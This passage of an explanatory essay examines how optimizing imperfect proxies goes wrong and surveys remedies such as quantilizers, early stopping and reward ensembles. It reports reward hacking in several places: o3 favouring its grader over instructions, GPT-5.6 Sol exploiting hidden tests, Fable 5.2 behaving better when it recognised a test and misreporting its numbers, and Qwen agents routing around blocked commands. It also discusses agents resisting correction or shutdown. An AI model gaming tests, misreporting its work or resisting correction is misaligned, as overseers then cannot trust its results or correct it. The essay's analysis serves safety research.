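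An agent that considers only three plans may be the product of a very strong search. Training scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and each adjustment builds on the last. Like the earlier step-by-step search through 10,000 two-way choices, training can move a model much further from ordinary behaviour than random sampling could, even if the finished agent never searches.

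Rogero describes a harmless case in which OpenAI used a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in its chatbot. The reward model gave slightly higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other creatures than to similar answers that didn't. The chatbot learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of its answers to train later models, and several versions ended up mentioning goblins too often. A small error in the reward model, applied repeatedly during training, was enough to cause this without any model having goblins as a goal.

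The same process can strengthen cheating, because the agent becomes more likely to repeat an exploit that raises its score in training. Training may even produce an agent that attends to the score itself. In an experiment by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, which Rogero also describes, researchers trained the model o3 on assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When human instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this tendency grew as training went on. An agent like this is closer to the tenant who pursues the feeling.

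Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers should set a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. They start from the fact that training never fully achieves its own objective. The shortfall of a trained model, measured on the objective itself, is the sum of three errors, none of which can be negative:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

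Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent the ideal policy. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet. Optimization error arises because training stops before it finds the best available network. Even if all three were zero, the objective would still be only a proxy for what the developers want.

If the gap between the proxy and the goal has a heavier tail than the goal, strong selection for the proxy can become useless or harmful, much as in the theorems of Kwa and colleagues. Developers can't measure the gap's tail because they have no formula for the goal, so they can't tell in advance when more selection will stop helping. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop early enough to leave a safety margin.

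The conclusion is reasonable as a precaution, but two steps in the argument are weak. One is the assumption that all three errors make a flawed objective more dangerous. Training that stops short of the highest proxy score may do less harm than training that reaches it, as in the recommendation system. This optimization error in effect limits optimization, though nobody has chosen the limit.

The other weak step goes from not knowing which tail is heavier to treating the harmful case as "a plausible default". Maier and colleagues support this step by pointing to the many ways an unmeasured attribute can go wrong. But they have not measured the tails, and they acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Gao and colleagues did find that the height of the peak was predictable for chatbots, but only because they used a second model in place of true utility.

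The argument is more convincing about what objectives omit than about how far the omitted attributes can move, since developers can test a chatbot every week and go back to last week's version if it has got worse. Maier and colleagues reply that a capable agent would resist correction because correction would lower its score. Such resistance would remove the limit that rollbacks place on damage, but it requires an agent that pursues its score consistently over time, and Grace doubts that commercial pressure will favour such agents.

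### Search against an automatic checker

Programmers often judge code by running it against a set of tests. This suits AI agents well, because the tests return a score within seconds and an agent can keep retrying. But if someone wants a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the tests contain only five lists, a program that just stores the five correct answers gets full marks. It can't sort any other list, so the tests omit almost the whole purpose of the program.

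METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that this kind of cheating could greatly change a model's measured ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

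| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The same work therefore looks about 24 times better under the most generous scoring than under the strictest. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, and the 95% confidence interval then runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

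Other 2026 figures vary widely. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, gives each model's cheating rate on coding problems that have no honest solution, with and without an instruction not to cheat. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports tentative results from a benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Transformer, an AI news publication, describes a similar test by OpenAI.

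| Model | Task | Cheating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An early version of one coding benchmark | Attempted in about 80% of runs | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Repairs to real software | 63% of successes retrieved a known solution | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45.0%, or 37.5% when told not to | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20.0% when told not to | *Reward Hacking* |
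| Claude Opus 5.5 | Honeypots | About 30% | peralice |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Honeypots | About 10% | peralice |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's test of temptation to cheat | 0.0% | Transformer |

These rates don't form a single trend. On an impossible problem, cheating is the only way to score, so the rate there is weak evidence of how often a model cheats when it could succeed honestly. According to Rogero, more capable models generally cheated more in two comparisons, each with an exception for one company's models, but cheated less overall in another.

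The low rates at the bottom of the table are also hard to interpret, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In one honeypot, peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring rule, and some of its honeypot solutions used different numbers from those it claimed to have used. OpenAI likewise warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

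METR, whose report needed OpenAI's approval before publication, was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. If OpenAI's monitoring catches overt cheating, METR reasoned, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more about a later model that showed far less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Proof checkers are much harder to exploit. They check a mathematical proof line by line and accept it only if every step follows from earlier ones, so an agent can try a billion approaches without making a false theorem more likely to pass, unless the checker has a bug. It is unusual for such a strong search to run against a proxy with almost no error in what it measures.

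People still have to write the theorem in the checker's language, and they can get it wrong. If two of their assumptions contradict each other, the agent can prove anything from them, including the intended conclusion. A strong search is more likely to find this shortcut than a weak one. A mathematician can catch the mistake by reading the formal statement, which is usually much faster than checking the proof.

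A correct proof may also fail to explain why the theorem is true. The checker accepts both ten illuminating pages and a million lines that nobody can follow. Understanding is a missing attribute here, so a search for any valid proof does not select for it. The immediate loss is limited, because a mathematician with an unreadable proof is no worse off than one with no proof. The loss is larger if such proofs replace work that would have produced understanding.

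### How close is close enough?

Even a strong optimizer might be safe if its utility function were close enough to the true one. Grace points out that people's values differ even after careful thought, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. A future shaped by an AI system with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by other people. Training a system to learn values from many examples might place its values in that region, and more data should bring them closer.

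Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. Yudkowsky's examples remove one value completely, such as the dislike of boredom. People make this kind of mistake when they write down their values from memory, just as a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose. An AI system that has learned from many photographs almost never leaves out the nose, and its errors are small enough that the result still looks like a face.

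The mathematics supports part of this reply. In the happiness and beauty example, halving the weight on beauty did little harm, while leaving beauty out let true utility fall without limit. The harm therefore depends largely on whether a learned utility function has small errors in everything or omits something. Learning from examples helps only with attributes that vary in the examples. Salt varies too little across ordinary meals to do much harm, so a system that learned people's tastes from them might learn almost nothing about the danger of 200 bouillon cubes.

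The comparison with faces also leaves out search strength. An image generator produces pictures that resemble its training examples, but a program that searches for the image a face detector scores highest can end up with a pattern no person would call a face. Grace's example is good evidence about agents that imitate ordinary human behaviour, but much weaker evidence about a process that maximizes a learned score.

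In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that slightly wrong values lead to a nearly worthless future if an agent has long-term goals and optimizes them extremely hard. But he thinks developers should build a different kind of agent, one that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to resist shutdown or otherwise go rogue. Such an agent can be wrong about a great deal, because its refusals need to work only in the dangerous situations it meets. It doesn't need a utility function that would be safe to maximize over every possible future.

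This proposal changes which options the agent searches more than it changes the agent's values. An agent that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless actions is somewhat less convenient for its user. If it fails to recognize 1% of harmful actions, the harm depends on whether it encounters any of them and has a reason to choose them. An agent with no strong long-term goal would rarely have such a reason, so both kinds of error could do fairly little harm.

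Carlsmith acknowledges that an agent with some long-term goals might look for the best plan that its refusals don't rule out. Dantzig had this problem each time he limited one food and the computer chose another. Coding agents have already done something similar on a small scale. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands that led to the answers, their agents tried other commands. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in AI systems smarter than people.

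### Consistent errors and random ones

Driving an attribute to an extreme takes many steps in the same direction. An agent that fails in a different way each time may cause accidents, but it is less likely to do this. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested which kind of failure is more common by asking models the same questions at least 30 times each and dividing their errors into two parts:

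error = bias² + variance

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias, while one whose answers scatter has variance. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. Newer models have since overtaken all the ones they tested.

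Models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but it also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of various sizes to imitate an optimizer step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent usually can't do this with an action it can take only once.

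Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.08. Incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although the larger model has a quarter of the total error and a tenth of the squared bias.

The tasks also had clear right answers, so their objectives omitted very little, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the rewards had meaningful errors. Where the reward is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models become more capable, because only the other errors shrink. Cheating on tests looks more like a case of a wrong reward, since the models use many different methods that all raise the score. On one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of the cheating episodes included explicit reasoning in favour of the exploit.

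A small consistent error can also outgrow a large random one. Suppose each of an agent's actions randomly moves a neglected attribute up or down by one unit, and also lowers it by 0.05 units. For a single action, variance makes up 99.75% of the mean squared error. The table shows how the random and consistent parts grow as actions accumulate, assuming the random movements are independent.

| Actions | Total consistent push | Typical random movement |
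|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 |

Someone who checked the attribute after every 100 actions would see mostly noise and might not notice the push. But if they restored the attribute to its original level each time, the push could lower it by at most five units between checks.

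## How can an optimizer be kept where errors stay cheap?

Restoring a neglected attribute after every 100 actions keeps it from drifting far, but someone has to know which attribute to restore. Several proposed remedies require less knowledge. Some weaken the search, some limit what the optimizer can change, and others let people revise the objective before much has gone wrong.

### Drawing from a trusted distribution

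Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent with a fixed limit on its search strength. It needs a trusted probability distribution γ over the available actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting actions by how likely a person would be to take them. The quantilizer sorts the actions by proxy utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a maximizer.

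Suppose that action a does an amount of harm c(a) that the proxy ignores, and that this amount is never negative. Drawing only from the top fraction makes each action in it 1/q times as likely as before, and rules out all the others. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so

expected harm ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · expected harm under γ

If people doing a certain job cause €2 of unnoticed harm on average, the average harm is at most €20 for a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of their actions and at most €200 for one that draws from the top 1%.

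The fake listings make up the cheapest 1% of the flats advertised online. A quantilizer that draws from the cheapest 10% of all listings therefore picks a fake 10% of the time, ten times as often as someone who chooses at random, which is as much harm as this limit allows. If it draws from the cheapest 1%, it always picks a fake.

A quantilizer doesn't optimize any harder when it has more options. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, whether there are a thousand options or a billion. In the example with 10,000 two-way choices, the plan with the highest proxy score had a true utility of −1,900. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of random plans gets, on average, 1.4 more true utility than an ordinary plan.

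According to MIRI, quantilization is also optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion, calls this the important part of Taylor's work. Suppose we know only that the harm averages at most C under γ. All of it might come from a single action, so an agent that makes this action k times as likely as under γ could cause expected harm of up to kC. To guarantee at most C/q, the agent can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score within that limit by making the best-scoring actions as likely as the limit allows.

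Someone who knows more about the harm can do better. A tenant who knows that fake listings ask for a deposit before a viewing can rule out any listing that does and take the cheapest flat left.

The guarantee depends on how safe γ is. If ordinary behaviour already carries a 1% risk of disaster, drawing from the top tenth of actions could raise the risk to 10%. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If an agent draws separately from the top tenth at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under γ. Drawing a whole ten-step plan from the top tenth of plans limits the factor to ten, but makes the search at each step much weaker.

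The assumption that harm is never negative matters too. If some actions have hidden benefits, these can cancel the hidden harms, so the average harm under γ may be zero even though every action in the top tenth is harmful.

An agent that only needs a good enough score might get it by building a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if γ assigns very low probability to handing decisions to a maximizer. This protection would weaken if people began to delegate that way routinely, since γ would then assign it a higher probability.

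### Penalties and early stopping

The penalty on KL divergence in chatbot training also keeps a system close to a trusted policy. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become than under that policy, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that increase over everything the system does. A rare action may therefore become many times more likely with little effect on the KL divergence.

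Drawing from the top tenth gives a divergence of log 10, or 2.3. An agent has a divergence of only 0.15 if it behaves normally 99% of the time and otherwise takes an action whose usual probability is one in a billion. Yet that action has become ten million times as likely, so if it does €1 billion of harm, the expected harm rises from €1 to €10 million. The divergence penalty still deters the agent unless the proxy score for this action is very high, so the penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails.

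Such penalties can still work well in practice, as they did in the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues.

Karwowski and colleagues propose early stopping, which needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, but no trusted policy. Any step at an angle of less than 90° − θ to the proxy also raises the true reward. The search stops when its next step would exceed that angle.

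In the earlier example, with a true utility of 2a + b and a proxy of a + 2b, the angle between the two directions is about 37 degrees, so steps within 53 degrees of the proxy's direction are safe. The search first moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches the frontier. Moving along the frontier would mean steps at 72 degrees to the proxy, so the search stops there, with a true utility of 1.33. If it continued, true utility would fall to 1.

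Stopping early loses utility when the proxy is better than its designers feared. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the same point would have lost 17% of the attainable utility. If the designers had known that the angle was at most 10 degrees, they could safely have continued the search. But designers who don't know that they have left something out will probably set θ too low.

### Holding missing attributes still

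A strong search does less damage if it can't change the attributes missing from the stated utility function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a proxy that equals true utility with every missing attribute fixed at its starting level. This proxy is therefore correct in any state where those attributes haven't changed (Proposition 2). If the optimizer visits only such states, any increase in the proxy is an equal increase in true utility.

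In the happiness and beauty example, the proxy is happiness alone and the highest attainable utility is 6.64. The table shows the effect of holding beauty constant.

| Start (happiness, beauty) | True utility at the start | After optimizing happiness freely | After optimizing happiness with beauty held still |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.58 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6 |

Both starting points leave some resources unused, and the robot can use these to increase happiness. But the recommendation system's starting point already uses all available resources, so the robot can't improve the proxy while diversity and well-being are held fixed. True utility therefore stays at 16, when it could have reached 20. The restriction prevents beneficial exchanges of well-being for revenue as well as harmful ones.

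It is also hard to keep an attribute unchanged without knowing what it is. Researchers working on impact minimization try to avoid this problem by limiting changes to the overall state of the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

Cruder limits are easier to impose. A tenant who searches in only one district, where commutes differ by at most 2 km, can lose at most €90 a month by forgetting the commute. Searching in one district also reduces variation in other things that differ between districts, such as noise, even if the tenant never thinks of them. However, the best flat may be in another district.

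### Changing the proxy along the way

In another version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. These checks aren't enough by themselves, because between two of them the robot might destroy a large amount of content diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. By Proposition 3, if the person has to allow for the worst case, the best choice is to switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing.

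They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy. Under Theorem 3, the person should put the most sensitive attributes into the proxy, which are those where extra resources add the most true utility. The robot then takes resources from attributes where they add less, so any small enough improvement in the proxy also raises true utility.

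In Proposition 4, the person repeats this step, updating the proxy as changes in the world alter the sensitivities. True utility keeps rising as long as the robot moves slowly relative to how often the person checks. The guarantee ends once the most sensitive missing attribute is as sensitive as those in the proxy, which can happen before true utility reaches its maximum.

Proposition 5 combines updating with the previous remedy to guarantee the best state. The proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps all the others constant. The table shows this method applied to the recommendation system from a new starting point. Each round continues until the proxy stops rising.

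| Round | Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue and well-being | 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| 2 | Engagement and revenue | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.40 | 19.4 |
| 3 | Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neth's main objection is that the method requires people to measure every attribute at some point and to know how much each one adds to true utility in every state. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. The first round's proxy already includes well-being, which the designers had found too hard to measure. The robot must also hold constant attributes that perhaps nobody can measure, and the proof relies on compactness, which Neth considers too strong an assumption.

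The objection seems less damaging to Theorem 3, which requires people to identify the attributes that currently matter most. People can often rank attributes without measuring them precisely. But they still have to consider every attribute, and the proxy has to weight the chosen ones correctly.

Neth's own suggestion is to build the best proxy possible, optimize it, and stop if true utility starts to fall, then look for a better proxy and try again. People need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much. Neth doesn't claim that this will find the best state, or even improve on the starting one, since optimizing the first proxy may do harm from the first step.

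Even the direction of change can be hard to judge. Some effects appear late. If the recommendation system's users complain only once revenue and engagement have both reached 7, true utility has by then fallen from its peak of 20 back to 16. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while the optimization is helping. Some harm comes too suddenly for gradual monitoring to catch, as when Pan and colleagues' traffic agent stopped merging.

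People also have to be able to stop the optimization. Neth points out that an institution may have legal reasons to keep pursuing a failing measure, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. He still thinks this problem is easier to solve than finding the right proxy for every state.

### Choosing without knowing the weights

When only the weights are uncertain, a person can look for an option that does reasonably well under every possible set of weights. In *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, Weber (2025) divides an option's weighted score by the best score any option gets under the same weights. The lowest value of this ratio across all possible weights is the option's performance index, and Weber recommends the option with the highest index.

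Finding the index takes less work than it might seem, because

ρ(x) = min over all weights of V(x) / V* = min over all attributes of xᵢ / xᵢ*

Here V* is the best total for a given set of weights, and xᵢ* is the best available score on attribute i. An option with at least 40% of the best score on every attribute has at least 40% of the best total, whatever the weights. Its share of the best total is lowest when all the weight is on its weakest attribute.

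For the tenant's three flats, the shares are as follows.

| | Rent | Commute | Shops | Performance index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 100% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Flat B | 67% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Flat C | 33% | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Without using any weights, the method picks flat B, which is also the best under the tenant's true weights, but the guarantee of 40% is weak. Weber also lets people rule out some weights. If the tenant knows that rent matters at least as much as the commute, and the commute at least as much as the shops, the best guarantee rises to 70%. It now belongs to flat A, which costs this tenant €30 a month compared with B, so a better guarantee can lead to a worse choice.

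Equal weights, another common choice when the true weights are unknown, can favour very lopsided options. In one of Weber's examples, they select an option with scores of 1, 2 and 60, which has less than a tenth of the best available score on each of the first two attributes. Weber's method selects an option with scores of 12, 6 and 36, which guarantees 27% of the best total whatever the weights. Another option, with scores of 22, 22 and 16, guarantees almost as much.

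The result doesn't depend on the units, since multiplying all the scores on an attribute by ten leaves the shares unchanged, but it does depend on where each scale starts. Suppose the tenant rescales every attribute to run from the worst to the best of the three flats, then adds 0.1 to every score because the method needs positive scores. Each flat is the worst on at least one attribute, so all three now have an index of 9%. Weber breaks ties by the average share, so the tenant would choose flat C and lose €135 a month.

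The guarantee covers only the attributes on the list. A flat with an excellent index may still be damp.

A similar idea for learned rewards is to train several reward models instead of one. Neth cites the reward-model ensembles of Coste and colleagues (2023) as an example of using several proxies and checking that the system does well on all of them. One way to do this is to give each answer the lowest score any of the models gives it.

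Suppose five models score each answer and the optimizer uses the lowest score. If each model has a 1% chance of scoring a certain bad answer far too highly, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five do so is one in ten billion. Using the lowest score also penalizes answers on which the models disagree. With normally distributed errors, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the penalty. This discourages unusual answers if the models disagree more about them.

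Models that learned from the same judgments may well share their errors. If the people who compared the answers didn't notice a false claim, all five models may reward it. As Neth says, a set of proxies can still miss an attribute that nobody can measure. An ensemble therefore protects against the models' separate mistakes much better than against an omission they share.

### Very different plans with nearly the same score

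On the quarter-circle frontier, the loss as a share of the best score is about half the square of the distance from the best point. A person who gives up 1% of the score can therefore move about 0.14 along the curve in either direction. Suppose utility is scaled so that the best score is 1, and a missing attribute adds one unit of utility for each unit moved. The move then gains 0.14 from the missing attribute and loses 0.01 from the score, so an optimizer that takes the highest score misses a net gain of about 0.13.

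Near a flat maximum, small errors in the weights therefore do little harm, but the stated score also hardly distinguishes between options that may differ greatly in what it omits. Operations researchers have developed a method that uses this flatness. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Willis and Petraglia, 1987) recommends giving the decision maker several plans that score almost as well as the best one but differ from one another as much as possible. The decision maker then chooses among them by the objectives that the model leaves out.

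Willis and Petraglia illustrate the method with Stigler's diet problem. The cheapest diet costs 10.86 cents a day at 1939 prices and consists of wheat flour, beef liver, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. They allowed the cost to rise by a fixed percentage and used a computer to minimize spending on those five foods.

| Extra cost allowed | Cost per day | Share spent on the original five foods | Foods in the new diet |
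|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.07 cents | 84% | Wheat flour, evaporated milk, lard, cabbage, spinach, navy beans |
| 10% | 11.90 cents | 50% | Wheat flour, corn meal, evaporated milk, lard, cabbage, spinach |
| 40% | 15.20 cents | 0% | Corn meal, evaporated milk, peanut butter, potatoes, sweet potatoes, lima beans |

To find more diets at the same cost, the computer next minimizes total spending on the foods that have appeared so far, and repeats this after each new diet. Willis and Petraglia produced six alternatives this way with a 10% allowance. A person can also mix the diets, which gives a menu of 17 foods without costing more. The usual algorithm never returns such a mixture as the single best solution, because it returns at most nine foods when there are nine nutritional requirements.

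Someone who sees several diets side by side can reject the inedible ones without explaining in advance what makes a diet edible. By contrast, Dantzig set each limit on a single food in response to a problem he had already noticed.

The plans have to be few enough for people to compare. In an alternative method, Willis and Petraglia had the computer optimize 18 random objectives, again keeping the cost within 10% of the minimum. They sorted the resulting diets into six groups and presented one from each.

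Plans that look different can still share a flaw. The computer varies the foods rather than the taste, and all six alternatives from the first method contain wheat flour, cabbage and spinach. Someone who can't stand cabbage would have to allow a larger increase in cost or tell the computer about the dislike. The method also relies on people noticing what is wrong with a plan, which is easy when the plan includes 200 bouillon cubes but much harder when it is a long computer program whose side effects appear only after it runs.
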